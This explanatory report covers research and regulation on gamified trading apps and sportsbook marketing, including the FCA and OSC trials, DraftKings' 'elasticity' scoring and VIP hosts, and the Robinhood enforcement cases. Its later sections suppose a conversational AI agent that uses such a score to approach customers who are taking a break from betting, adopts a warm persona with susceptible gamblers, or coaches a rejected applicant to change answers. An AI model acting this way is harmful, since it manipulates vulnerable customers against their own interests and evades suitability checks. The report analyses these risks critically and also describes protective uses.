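Push notifications increased the number of trades by 11%, and the prize draw increased it by 12%. Flashing prices had no effect, and the small increase with the leaderboard could be due to chance.

Push notifications and the prize draw also moved trades towards the riskiest investments. The evidence on notifications is fairly strong, but the messages never mentioned the low-risk funds, so they may have worked just by drawing attention to the other companies. The prize draw rewarded all purchases equally. Its 2-point effect is barely significant by the usual statistical test and would fail the stricter test that Gathergood and colleagues applied to their main outcomes.

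None of the features clearly made the final portfolio riskier. People can buy and sell more of a risky stock, which makes it a larger part of their trades but not of what they hold at the end. However, the margin of error on the final portfolio is about 2 percentage points either way, so notifications could have raised the proportion held in high-risk stocks by as much as 3.6 percentage points.

This measure also leaves out cash. Participants with the plain app ended with 26% of their starting money uninvested. The leaderboard reduced that share by 2.8 percentage points, and push notifications increased it by the same amount. So the leaderboard may have led people to put more money at risk without clearly increasing the number of trades, while notifications increased trading but left people with more cash. Both cash results are less certain than the main ones, because the researchers did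 not correct for testing many outcomes.

Each additional trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, so the 1.5 extra trades from notifications cost participants less than a tenth of a penny. Individual returns varied by about 29 percentage points around the average, so the trial could not realistically have detected such a small loss.

Participants lost far more money by typing less. People who saw push notifications typed 3.8 fewer codes and so earned 3.8 pence less, a quarter of what participants with the plain app earned from typing. Those in the prize draw gave up 3.1 pence in typing earnings for a chance of winning that was worth about 0.1 pence. Notifications may have reduced typing partly by interrupting people, but all four features reduced it, including the two that didn't clearly increase trading. None of the features led people to open the information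 on past performance and risk more often, and flashing prices led them to open it about 10% less often.

### Which groups reacted most

The averages in the table understate the reaction among the participants who knew least about investing. About 13% of participants answered at most one of three basic questions about interest, inflation and diversification correctly. In this group, the leaderboard raised the number of trades by about 28%, from 12.6 to 16.2, based on the regression estimates. It had almost no effect on everyone else. Flashing prices increased trading by about 16% in the low-scoring group and slightly reduced it among the rest.

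Push notifications increased trading by about 17% among women and 4% or 5% among men. The difference was similar for the prize draw. People with low financial resilience, meaning little money left over each month or little to live on if they lost their income, did not react more than others. People who reported gambling-like investing did not react more either, though only about 40% of participants answered the questions about it.

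Among people aged 18 to 34, notifications, the leaderboard and the prize draw each raised the high-risk share of the final portfolio by roughly 4 to 5 percentage points. None did so among older participants. Gathergood and colleagues are concerned by this because many new users of trading apps are young.

This result is open to doubt because the researchers compared all four features with the same group of young people using the plain app. If that group happened to be unusually cautious, all four features would appear to encourage risk. Younger participants held less risk than older ones with the plain app but more with each of the four features. The age difference was about the same size for all four, even flashing prices, which had little effect on anything else. Repeating the trial could settle the question.

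Some of the other group differences may also be due to chance. The researchers made 48 such comparisons for trades and final portfolios, and nine were statistically significant, though chance alone would produce two or three. The difference by financial knowledge is more convincing than most because it remained after they accounted for age and gender.

### The Ontario experiments

The Ontario Securities Commission found a much larger effect of points in *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022). In its experiment, 2,430 Canadians traded six fictitious stocks over seven simulated weeks, starting with $10,000 of play money. Their final balance determined a bonus of up to $1.70. One group received 100 points for each purchase or sale, and 1,200 points were worth one cent.

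People who received points made 25.5 trades on average, compared with 18.4 for people who did not. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the OSC estimated the increase at 39%. The seven extra trades earned each person about 0.6 cents.

The difference between 39% in Ontario and 12% in Britain probably has several causes. Trades were free in Ontario, whereas the FCA charged 2%. The Canadian participants also had no other task, while the British participants could earn money by typing. Robinhood charges no commission on shares, which is closer to the Ontario experiment, but customers with jobs and families have other things to do, which is closer to the FCA's.

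Points did not make portfolios less diversified or change people's final balances. The six stocks were all volatile, came from small technology companies and had similar risks, so the experiment could not show whether points would lead people to choose riskier investments.

A third group saw a list of the three most traded stocks each week. They traded no more often than people without the list, but the listed stocks made up 50% of the value of their trades instead of 44%. Such a shift can hurt investors even if they don't trade more. The OSC cites a study in which the stocks that an app's customers bought most each day did 4.7% worse than expected over the next 20 days. It also cites research that found prominent lists of stocks with large price moves did not hurt the returns of customers at two German banks. Those customers were 45 years old on average and had nine years of experience.

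The second experiment, in the OSC's *Gamification Revisited*, tested social features on 3,509 Canadians in a similar simulation. The OSC chose some stocks to promote each week and varied how participants heard about them.

| Feature | Trading in promoted stocks | Number of trades |
|---|---|---|
| Feed of posts from other traders | 12% more | 11% fewer, possibly chance |
| Option to copy a successful trader | 18% more | No clear change |
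| Table of how many people bought and sold each stock | No clear change | No clear change |
| Leaderboard of weekly returns | Not applicable | 14% fewer |

The OSC had expected the leaderboard to increase trading. People near the top and bottom traded less than those in the middle, so the OSC suggests that the effect may depend on a person's position, though it says more research may be needed to confirm this. Together, the OSC's and FCA's results suggest that a leaderboard's effect depends heavily on who sees it and how well they are doing.

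The OSC attributes the other results to the effort each feature required of participants. The successful trader's page gave the exact amount to buy or sell, and the posts named a stock and gave an opinion on it. The table gave only numbers, and participants had to work out what to do with them. This explanation fits the pattern, but the features also differed in other ways. For example, the posts, unlike the table, told people why someone was excited about a stock.

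Gamification can also encourage people to spread their risk. *Ontario Securities Commission Publishes Research On Using Gamification To Improve Investor Outcomes* summarises the latest experiment, in which over 4,000 people divided $10,000 of play money among eight stocks. Badges, a diversification score, a diversification leaderboard and a savings-style goal with a progress tracker each increased diversification by 3.5% to 4.5%. These effects were small, but they came from the kinds of features that worry regulators.

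### Confetti, badges and the choice of app

Celebratory messages and badges had a smaller effect on trading than Ontario's points did. *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, reports an online experiment in which these features raised trading volume by 5.17% on average. According to Gathergood and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper, the increase was 12.5% among people who preferred platforms with such features, and these people also tended to know less about finance.

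Badges seem to increase or reduce risk-taking depending on what people get them for. Gathergood and colleagues also describe a 2023 laboratory experiment by Broihanne for France's financial markets regulator. Badges for risky portfolios led people to put more money in the risky asset, and badges for safe portfolios led them to put more in the safe one. Confetti and encouraging messages after trades had no effect on risk. So these celebrations may make trading more enjoyable, and even more frequent, without making each trade riskier.

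Chapkovski and colleagues also estimated that the features themselves accounted for 30% of the difference between gamified and plain platforms, and the kinds of people who chose each platform accounted for the other 70%. By that estimate, if customers made 20 trades a month on a gamified app and 10 on a plain one, the features would have caused about three of the ten extra trades.

*Gaming trading* (2022), an FCA survey of more than 3,000 app users, compared customers of four trading apps with customers of a more traditional platform's app, which had none of the features that concerned the FCA. It adapted a standard questionnaire to measure gambling-like behaviour, asking, for example, whether people had invested more than they could afford to lose. About 1 in 27 scored in the range for problem gambling, close to the 1 in 29 found among online gamblers. More than a fifth scored as at least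 "at risk", and such scores were more common on apps with more of the features of concern.

The survey can't show that the features caused this behaviour, and the FCA doesn't claim it does. Someone who enjoys gambling may choose an app because it has prizes and frequent alerts. The FCA adjusted for demographic differences, but people of the same age and sex can have very different appetites for excitement.

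The apps also sold different products. At two apps that sold crypto, almost half of the customers surveyed held investments that might be too risky for them, judging by their answers to a hypothetical investment choice. The share was much lower at the apps without crypto, though still higher than at the traditional platform. Access to crypto may explain much of the difference between the apps.

### Push messages in real accounts

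The best evidence that a prompt can increase the risk of a trade with real money comes from a broker that sent customers standard messages about stocks, for example that a share had fallen by more than 5%. *Attention triggers and investors' risk-taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2022) compared how behaviour changed among customers who received a message with how it changed over the same period among customers who did not, a method called difference-in-differences.

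Trades that followed a message had leverage 19 percentage points higher on average. Leverage is the size of a position relative to the customer's own money. If a customer with $1,000 would otherwise have taken a $5,000 position, an extra 19 points would make it $5,190, and a 10% fall would cost the customer $519 instead of $500. The change to one trade is small, but it could add up for someone who reacts to every message.

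The messages were not randomly assigned, so the result depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed in the same way without them. The study by Arnold and colleagues still complements the FCA's trial because its investors were risking their own savings. The FCA randomised its notifications, but its participants had only 50 pence to invest and could not borrow.

Real customers may trade more often after a message, too. Gathergood and colleagues cite a 2022 dissertation by Moss, which found that notifications about price moves of 5% or more increased trading on Robinhood by 25% immediately afterwards. Some of those customers may only have traded sooner than they had planned, in which case the increase over a month would be smaller.

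The studies differ in which groups reacted most. Men, younger people and less experienced investors increased their leverage most in the brokerage data, whereas women increased their number of trades most in the FCA's trial. A firm that checked only one of these outcomes could miss the customers most affected by the other.

Notifications can also help some investors. In Chapkovski and colleagues' experiment, messages about price trends improved learning among people with accurate beliefs about how prices move, but reinforced the mistakes of people with inaccurate beliefs. An app that sends every customer the same true message can therefore help some and mislead others.

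### Features an agent could reproduce

None of these trials included a conversational AI agent, so their results apply to agents only by inference. An agent could easily put some of the tested features into words, but others depend on a visual display.

Prompts would be the easiest feature for an AI agent to reproduce. An agent could open a chat with the same sentence about Company F's recent gains, which might well have a similar effect. It could also choose a stock the customer already follows and write at the time of day when he usually trades. But the customer could ask whether recent gains predict anything, and an honest agent would tell him that they generally don't. This evidence applies less to an agent that only replies when the customer writes first. FanDuel's AceAI, for example, does not propose bets unless asked, though Robinhood's Cortex sometimes ends an answer with a question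 that the customer can tap.

Agents could also tell customers what other people are buying. The OSC's results suggest that giving only the number of buyers would have little effect, while naming a stock with a reason and an amount could have more. The OSC also expects a personalised message, such as one saying that 80% of "investors like you" are buying a stock, to be at least as influential as a list of popular stocks, but has not tested this. People in its copying experiment had to enter each trade themselves. An agent that mentioned a popular stock and drafted the order would remove most of that work, so it could have a larger effect.

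Praise by itself is less likely to increase risk-taking, judging by Broihanne's results for encouraging messages and Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that flattery only weakly predicted people's choices. Praise for a particular kind of trade might work more like a badge. Some customers might do more of whatever an agent congratulated them for, whether that was making bold trades or spreading their money across several funds.

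An agent could announce points and prizes, but the firm would still have to offer them, and a customer would probably react much the same if a banner announced them. Flashing prices have no obvious equivalent in conversation. An agent could tell a customer how his returns rank against other people's, but the leaderboard results are too inconsistent to predict how he would respond.

Researchers could test the prompts in a simulated app like the FCA's. One group would see a prompt as a pop-up, a second would get the same prompt from an agent they could reply to, and a third would get no prompt. If participants could also borrow money in the simulation, the trial could measure both how often they traded and how much they risked on each trade.

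## DraftKings' customer scoring and VIP hosts

In the trials of trading apps, everyone in a group saw the same prompt. A sportsbook can instead predict which customers will react to a promotion and send it only to them. On 19 September 2026, The New York Times reported that DraftKings had built a machine-learning model for this purpose. The model scored customers, and the company reached them through ordinary emails, texts and notifications, not through a conversational AI agent. DraftKings also employs VIP hosts, who keep in touch with high-spending customers and offer them perks. A future agent could do a host's job and use such a score to decide whom to approach.

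### How the score worked

DraftKings began building the model for its online casino in mid-2023, and similar models for sports betting at about the same time, according to *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026). Levine summarises a lawsuit that takes most of its account of the model from the Times, whose reporters interviewed more than 40 former employees and reviewed internal memos and betting records.

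The model calculated a score for each customer from dozens of facts, such as how often he played, his daily balance and how much he lost relative to his stakes, and from a separate estimate of how likely he was to stop gambling. Employees called the score "elasticity", an economist's term for how strongly one thing responds to another. A high score meant DraftKings expected the customer to lose a lot for each promotion it gave him. The company marked customers with below-average scores for fewer offers.

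Jayden Butts, a former data analyst, tested the model on real customers. He told the Times that the core question was whether a person would "give us more than we're giving them". Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes him as saying that if so, the company should "open the floodgates".

A simple version of such a score, which may differ from DraftKings' own, is

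score = (expected loss with the offer − expected loss without it) ÷ cost of the offer

Suppose DraftKings can give a $20 credit to either of two casino customers, who play games with a 5% hold. Ann normally stakes $1,000 a week and would stake $1,100 with the credit. Ben normally stakes $400 and would stake $1,600.

| Customer | Expected loss without the offer | Expected loss with the offer | Extra loss minus the $20 cost | Score |
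|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $50 | $55 | −$15 | 0.25 |
| Ben | $20 | $80 | +$40 | 3 |

Ann is worth more to the company in a normal week, but the company would lose $15 by sending her the credit and gains $40 by sending it to Ben. Ann would have been $15 better off with the credit, whereas Ben ends up $40 worse off on average, even after counting the $20 he received. A company that follows the score therefore sends bonuses to customers who lose money as a result, rather than to those who would benefit.

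This score is close to a forecast of how much extra risk each customer can be induced to take. Such forecasts are hard to make from past records alone. If DraftKings was already sending most of its bonuses to heavy gamblers, the model could have counted their usual gambling as a response to the bonuses. Butts's test could have checked for this if he compared customers who received offers with a random group who did not. In that case, DraftKings also has a direct measure of how much personalised promotions increase real losses.

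Ben might have a high score because he has money to spare and enjoys a bonus, or because he can't stop once he starts, and the score is the same either way. Two other former employees told the Times they had warned that this kind of targeting could exploit problem gamblers, and that they were instructed not to add protections.

### The shelved harm model and DraftKings' reply

Another team at DraftKings built a model to predict which customers would develop a gambling problem. Jake Shannin, a member of the team, told the Times that even simple rules could predict this better than guessing. The team was due to present its work in early 2025 to officials including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gaming officer, but the company cancelled the meeting on the day it was scheduled to take place. Two former employees said that DraftKings had also shelved two other attempts.

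Kalani said the company's leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling. They judged that it "wasn't evidence-based" and that DraftKings' existing system was better.

Shannin and Kalani may both be right about the model's accuracy. Suppose 30 of 1,000 customers have a gambling problem, and a model correctly flags 18 of them but also flags 97 of the other 970. That is far better than guessing, yet only about one in six flagged customers has a problem. Closing all 115 accounts would be hard to justify. But the company could stop sending those customers bonuses, and the 97 flagged by mistake would lose very little. The evidence needed to use a harm model therefore depends on what the company would do about the customers it flags. DraftKings was willing to try the elasticity model on real customers, and it could have tried the harm model in the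 same limited way.

Kalani also told the Times that the promotional tools were no different from those other companies use to attract customers, and that people who bet within their means are paying for entertainment. The method is common in marketing. A supermarket, for example, would rather send a coupon to someone who will buy more because of it than to someone who was coming anyway. But the supermarket's customer gets more groceries for the extra money, while a casino customer gets more play, which may be worth the price to him if he is choosing freely but is worth much less if he is trying to win back money he needs for rent.

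The Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and survey other operators, according to *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (Tupikova, 2026).

### The proposed class action

On 30 September, Daniel Vest, a DraftKings customer from West Virginia, sued the company in federal court in Boston. He wants to represent everyone whom the model flagged or who received promotions because of it. He is asking the court to make DraftKings return the money that customers paid after it targeted them, pay damages and end the practice. When Levine wrote on 5 October, no judge had certified the class or ruled on any of the claims, and DraftKings had not had a chance to answer them in court.

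The lawsuit adds little independent evidence about how the model worked, because it relies heavily on the Times. Its new material is Vest's own experience. He alleges that DraftKings sent him about 70 or more messages in roughly 30 days, and that some offers arrived after he had gone a few days without betting. If true, this shows persistent marketing but not that the model selected him, since customers with low scores may also have received many messages.

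Vest's main legal argument concerns DraftKings' privacy notices, which state that the company may use customers' information to assess whether they are playing responsibly. He argues that it used the information for the opposite purpose. DraftKings could reply that "may" is not a promise. Vest also claims that the company broke Massachusetts law by not telling customers that it used AI in its marketing (Chaffin, 2026, *DraftKings Targets Problem Gamblers Using AI, Lawsuit Claims*).

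### ProPublica's test

*I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026), published by the news organisation ProPublica on 26 September, shows what DraftKings' promotions and warnings look like to a customer. Reporter Jake Pearson spent ten weeks imitating a compulsive gambler and lost $10,000. He had been a cautious bettor who staked about $40, but for the article he raised his bets after losses, jumped between sports and bet up to $1,500 on a game. He once placed 64 bets on tennis in two hours, and he played 500 rounds of blackjack in a weekend.

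About a week into the test, in April, Pearson lost nearly $1,800 in one night chasing losses on basketball. The next day, DraftKings invited him to its VIP Showcase, a three-week tryout with weekly promotions. By the end, he had deposited $5,800, and in May the company made him a VIP with a personal host, according to Novaknown's *DraftKings Gave a VIP $1,250 in Betting Credits After a Gambling Cool-Off* (2026).

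DraftKings did show Pearson warnings. The first came after he had lost thousands of dollars, and it was required by law rather than triggered by his betting pattern. He tapped "I Understand" and kept betting. On 7 May, DraftKings showed him a video about responsible gambling and, hours later, promoted rapid bets on baseball with the words "Bet, settle, repeat!" The company counted 32 safety notices during the test, including emails it sent to every customer. By Pearson's count, the app showed him notices about his betting on 14 of the 71 days he gambled.

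The strongest safeguard was a three-day cool-off that he activated himself in June, which prevented him from logging in. Promotions eased immediately afterwards, but less than a week after the cool-off ended, he offered to deposit $5,000 and his host added $1,250 in betting credits. Ohio's regulators have since proposed limiting when sportsbooks can advertise to people who have opted into such tools (Pearson, 2026, *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*).

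This evidence comes from one betting account, and the timing of the VIP invitation does not prove that chasing losses caused it, because DraftKings may invite anyone who stakes enough in a week. A better test would compare invitation rates across perhaps 40 accounts that staked the same total, half betting steadily and half chasing losses. Pearson was also acting, so his losses can't show how much the promotions would have changed a real compulsive gambler's behaviour.

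Kalani said that DraftKings' system had worked as intended and that Pearson's activity had not triggered a manual review. She cautioned against drawing conclusions about other customers. But if the system applies the same rules to everyone, another customer with the same betting record would presumably not get a manual review either. She also said that DraftKings closes accounts because of betting history "all the time", but the company would not tell ProPublica how many.

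ProPublica later profiled a real customer, Joe Early, in *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026). Early, a restaurant manager now in recovery for a gambling addiction, lost more than $100,000 on DraftKings in about two years. He reached the second-highest VIP tier and, on the way, crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify possible problem gamblers. The company sent him nearly 300 responsible gambling messages, but he doesn't remember any of them interrupting his betting. Pearson and colleagues also found that VIP customers climb the tiers faster when they make riskier bets, which gives them a reason to choose bets such as parlays.

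### How VIP hosts work

Sportsbooks assign hosts to customers according to how much they bet. At PointsBet, a sportsbook that Fanatics later bought, VIPs made up 0.5% of customers and generated more than 70% of revenue in 2019 and 2020, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025). At those rates, if 1,000 customers brought in $100,000, the five VIPs would account for about $14,000 each and everyone else for about $30 each. It therefore makes sense for a sportsbook to pay an employee to look after the VIPs but not the other customers.

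A host's work looks a lot like friendship. In *Sports Betting Sites Make It All Too Easy*, a primary school teacher named Matt describes a DraftKings host who texted him almost every day to check in and offer bonuses and free tickets. Matt said DraftKings never asked what he did for a living or whether he could afford his bets. A host is the closest human precedent for an AI agent with a warm persona and a sales aim, because the host remembers the customer's family and favourite team and works for a company that earns money when the customer bets.

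In August 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representatives Paul Tonko and Valerie Foushee wrote to FanDuel about a customer named Terry Thompson. According to their letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026), Thompson's VIP manager often encouraged him to bet more than he could afford, and FanDuel gave him champagne and Super Bowl tickets. In late 2024, when he was deep in debt, the company sent him a video in which the baseball player Bryce Harper wished him a happy Thanksgiving and mentioned his son. Harper has said he recorded it through the video service Cameo and did not know about Thompson's addiction or that FanDuel would use it as a VIP reward.

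Thompson is suing FanDuel and DraftKings, among others, in Philadelphia, and the defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case. He staked about $18.5 million at FanDuel and lost about $1.52 million, and he lost another $336,000 at DraftKings, according to Popular Information's *New lawsuit alleges DraftKings and FanDuel are digital heroin*. His FanDuel losses were about 8% of his stakes. He could stake far more than he lost because he kept betting his winnings. When a host keeps a customer playing, the sportsbook gets its cut of each bet.

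The lawmakers asked FanDuel to end its VIP programme. They also asked whether it targets people on a losing streak or cutting back, how many customers tried to stop but received perks instead, and whether it trains managers to build personal relationships to encourage gambling. FanDuel replied four days later that it had spent $158 million on responsible gambling in 2025 and extensively reviews customers' betting history before offering them VIP status. It did not directly answer many of the questions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers accuse FanDuel of ‘promoting addiction’ amid battle over VIP promotions*. The lawmakers called the reply "misleading and incomplete" and sent eight more questions. *Lawmakers Demand FanDuel Hand Over the 30 Celebrity Videos* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that by October they wanted copies of 30 celebrity videos that FanDuel had sent to VIPs.

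They then sent questions to DraftKings and five other companies. DraftKings replied in November that it does not target customers who are likely to lose, but it withheld figures on VIPs' losses and revenue (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). That denial seems inconsistent with what former employees told the Times about the elasticity score, unless DraftKings has stopped using the score or means something narrower by "target". Data on losses before and after promotions would help settle this.

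It is also hard to tell how much hosts add to their customers' losses. Kavita Fischer, the psychiatrist in the Journal's story, alleges in a lawsuit that she lost over $153,000 in about three months after DraftKings made her a VIP. She made 446 deposits in that time, almost five a day, according to Front Office Sports' *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program Preyed on Gambling Addict*. But sportsbooks give hosts to people who are already betting heavily, often while their betting is rising, so some of the later losses would probably have happened anyway. A sportsbook could measure the hosts' effect by giving them to a random half of the customers who qualify, but that would be a troubling experiment on people who might be addicted. It could ethically stop sending sales messages to a random half of its current VIPs instead.

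### If a score directed an agent

Suppose a sportsbook connected an elasticity score to a conversational agent. Each week it would use the score to select the customers most likely to respond. The agent would message one of them at a promising moment, perhaps after three days without a bet, and mention the team he follows. If he said he was taking a break, the agent could ask how he was doing and bring up Sunday's match later. His replies and bets would feed into the next week's score.

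Such an agent would cost much less than a bonus or a host. The $20 credit lost the company money on Ann because it raised her expected losses by only $5. If a chat message costing one cent had the same effect on her betting, the company would gain $4.99, and Ann would be $5 worse off instead of $15 better off. Sportsbooks could give customers worth $30 the sort of attention they now reserve for those worth $14,000.

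An operator could also use the score to choose the agent's persona. Suppose a warm manner raises weekly losses by $40 for 50 customers out of 1,000 and has no effect on the others. The average increase would be only $2 per customer, which a trial could easily miss. But a system that tried the agent with and without the warm manner on each customer, and kept whichever was more profitable, might gradually learn to be warm with those 50. It is uncertain whether a model could reliably identify them, because betting results vary so much from week to week.

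A company could use the same technology to protect customers. It could stop the agent from starting conversations with anyone a harm model had flagged, or have it suggest a deposit limit when a customer's losses rose sharply after bonuses. The company would then be treating a high elasticity score as a reason for caution.

No account of DraftKings' model, including the lawsuit, connects it to a conversational agent, and there is no public evidence in these cases that any sportsbook has connected the two. *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply* (Mitic, 2026) reports that DraftKings described limits on its use of AI in its November reply to Congress. FanDuel's AceAI responds only after a customer writes to it. However, a former FanDuel employee told CBS News in September that the company had used customer data to find people who were taking a break and entice them back.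 If he is right, FanDuel already has a way to choose whom to contact and when, as well as an assistant that can build the bet.

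## US securities rules, from the Robinhood cases to AI agents

US regulators have penalised Robinhood several times over how it treated inexperienced customers, but none of the cases established that the design of a trading app can itself break the law. Massachusetts came closest with a case over gamification, which it brought in 2020 and settled in 2024. FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), fined Robinhood in 2021 and 2025, mostly for other failings. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have covered both app design and AI agents, but withdrew it in 2025. Brokers that offer agents therefore work under older rules written for human salespeople.

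| Action | Legal basis | Sum | Was design itself found unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts complaint, 2020 | Unethical practices, state fiduciary rule, supervision | None until the settlement | Alleged, never decided |
| FINRA, 2021 | Misleading information, options approval, supervision | $57 million fine, about $12.6 million restitution | No |
| Massachusetts high court, 2023 | The state's power to make its fiduciary rule | None | Not considered |
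| Massachusetts settlement, 2024 | Commercial honour, supervision | $7.5 million | No, but Robinhood had to give up some features |
| FINRA, 2025 | Disclosure, money-laundering checks, supervision | $26 million fine, $3.75 million restitution | No |

### The gamification charges in Massachusetts

According to the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Administrative Complaint*, filed in December 2020, Robinhood's app showed customers digital confetti after every trade. Customers could move up the waiting list for a new cash account by tapping a picture of a debit card up to 1,000 times a day. Customers who had not yet traded might receive a message that began "Choosing stocks is hard" and linked to a list of the stocks whose prices had moved most.

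The lists are the most relevant to AI agents. Robinhood's home screen showed new customers the most popular stocks on its platform, and the company did not check whether those stocks suited them. The Division compared this to a broker who hands a customer a list, acts surprised when the customer buys from it, and then denies recommending anything. If that comparison is right, much of what an agent tells customers could also count as a recommendation.

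The Division also found that at least 670 customers with little or no investment experience averaged five or more trades a day, and that one with no experience made 12,748 trades in just over six months. These figures don't show that the features caused the trading. Even if all 670 customers lived in Massachusetts, they held only about one in 730 of Robinhood's accounts there. In the trials of gamified apps, the strongest feature raised the average number of trades by 39%, far too little to turn an occasional investor into someone who trades 92 times a day.

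The Division also alleged that Robinhood had approved at least 680 Massachusetts customers for options trading although they did not meet the company's own criteria. This charge was easier to prove because the Division could compare each approval with Robinhood's written policy, without relying on a theory of gamification.

The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Galvin Charges Robinhood Over Gamification and Options Trading* (2020) announced this as the first case under the state's new fiduciary rule. A fiduciary has to put the customer's interests first. The complaint covered conduct since December 2017, but the state began enforcing the rule only in September 2020, so the rule could apply to only the last few months of that conduct.

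### The 2023 ruling on the fiduciary rule

Robinhood sued to strike down the fiduciary rule, and a trial judge agreed that the state had exceeded its powers. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reversed that decision in August 2023. In *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth & another*, Justice Wendlandt (2023) wrote that the state could set a stricter standard than the federal Regulation Best Interest.

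Under the federal rule, a broker that makes a recommendation may not put its own interest ahead of the customer's. The Massachusetts rule requires brokers to make recommendations without regard to anyone's interest but the customer's, and disclosing a conflict does not satisfy it. Under the federal rule, a broker choosing between two funds that suit a customer equally well could probably recommend the one that pays it more, if it disclosed the conflict. In Massachusetts, the broker's revenue should play no part in the choice, so a broker there would find it hard to defend an AI agent whose instructions mentioned revenue at all.

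Both rules apply only if the broker gives advice or makes a recommendation, and Robinhood said it did neither because its customers direct their own trading. The court did not resolve that dispute. It decided only that the state's rule was valid, so the state's case could continue.

### What the settlement barred

The case ended five months later with the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024). Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings about its app. The $7.5 million settlement also covered an investigation into a 2021 data breach that exposed the contact details of about 117,000 people in the state. The order does not divide the sum between the two matters.

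The order no longer included the fiduciary charge. The Division relied instead on a broker's duties to observe "high standards of commercial honor" and to supervise its business. It faulted Robinhood for failing to supervise its engagement features properly, not for having them. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges* quotes a statement that the order does not find that the features themselves broke the rules or had a bad influence on customers, which is a fair reading. The state's original theory, as Vinson & Elkins' *Game Over* explains it, was that Robinhood steered people towards trades without considering what was good for any of them. No court or hearing officer tested that theory.

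The order also describes some features more mildly than the complaint, which alleged that confetti fell after each trade. According to the order, it fell after a customer's first trade. If the order is right, the confetti could hardly have rewarded frequent trading.

Robinhood nevertheless agreed to permanent limits for its Massachusetts customers:

- no confetti or other celebratory images tied directly to how often people trade
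- no features that mimic games of chance, such as the scratch-off ticket that revealed a free stock
- no waiting lists that reward tapping
- no general push notifications promoting particular lists
- no emojis while a customer makes a trade

The order let Robinhood keep its lists of popular stocks if it added a note that the lists reflect its own data. Robinhood had already dropped the confetti and the scratch-off ticket in spring 2021, so the order's main effect on those two features is to keep the company from bringing them back.

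These limits would restrict an AI agent only slightly. An agent could write "great move" after every purchase without using a celebratory image, as long as it left out emoji. An agent that messaged a customer about a single stock he follows would not be sending a general notification about a list. But such a personal message is more likely to count as a recommendation, so a broker could avoid the settlement's terms and still become subject to Regulation Best Interest.

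### FINRA's cases against Robinhood

FINRA's 2021 case included a direct precedent for automated decisions. To approve customers for options trading, Robinhood used software known internally as "option account approval bots", with only limited staff oversight. FINRA found that the bots often approved customers whose answers were inconsistent or illogical. According to the Massachusetts order, for example, Robinhood approved people under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience trading options, and others it had rejected only minutes earlier.

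A broker has to approve each customer for options before accepting his first options order, and FINRA requires this even if the customer directs his own trades without a recommendation. An AI agent could ask a 20-year-old who claims three years' experience how he got it, but it could also tell a rejected customer which answer to change. A broker that measured the agent by how many applications customers completed might not notice that it was doing this.

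FINRA also found that Robinhood had given millions of customers false or misleading information, including about their cash and their risk of loss. One of the customers shown an inaccurate negative balance took his own life in June 2020, and his note expressed confusion about how he could have borrowed to invest. FINRA's main findings did not concern game features. The finding about false balances comes closest in these cases to a finding about design, because the error was in what the screen displayed. But FINRA objected to the information being wrong, and a screen can also manipulate customers with accurate information.

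The 2025 case was mostly about matters far from app design, such as money-laundering checks and trade reports, but two of FINRA's findings are relevant to AI agents. First, Robinhood had paid social media influencers to promote it and failed to supervise their posts, some of which were unbalanced or made promises. A broker can therefore be disciplined for what outsiders say on its behalf, which should worry any firm that offers an agent built on another company's model. Second, Robinhood had given customers incomplete information about "collaring", its practice of turning an order to buy at the market price into one with a price limit. Some of those orders failed, and customers who tried again paid more. An agent that turns a loose request into an order makes many similar choices that the customer may not know about.

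### The SEC's proposal to remove conflicts

In July 2023, the SEC voted 3–2 to propose a rule on conflicts of interest in the use of what it called predictive data analytics. The rule would have applied to brokers and investment advisers whether or not they made a recommendation. It would have covered algorithms, models and similar methods that predict, guide or direct people's investment behaviour or its results. These would have included software that chooses which prompts each customer sees and, almost certainly, Robinhood's assistant Cortex.

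A firm would have had to work through these steps.

1. Look for conflicts in each use of the technology with investors. A conflict existed whenever the technology took the firm's own interest into account.
2. Decide whether the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investors'.
3. If it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

Suppose an agent chooses which investment idea to mention by adding a score for the customer's benefit to a score for the broker's revenue. A stock fund scores 10 for benefit and 1 for revenue, while an options trade scores 7 and 6. The agent mentions the options trade because its total is 13 and the fund's is 11, even though the fund is better for the customer. The broker could eliminate the conflict by removing the revenue score, or neutralise it by using revenue only to break ties. Either way, the fund would win by 10 to 7.

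The proposal would probably also have covered an agent that engineers had tuned to produce trades, even if nobody had told it to sell. Firms would have had to test for such conflicts before using the technology and periodically afterwards.

The SEC did not think disclosure was enough. It reasoned that such technology can change quickly, treat each investor differently, reach huge numbers of people and exploit their psychological biases. Customers might not understand a notice about it, or might be unable to resist the influence even if they did. Later experiments partly support this. In a Bayreuth experiment, telling investors that a bank had an interest in its chatbot's advice made no detectable difference, but in another, showing people a political chatbot's full instructions halved its effect.

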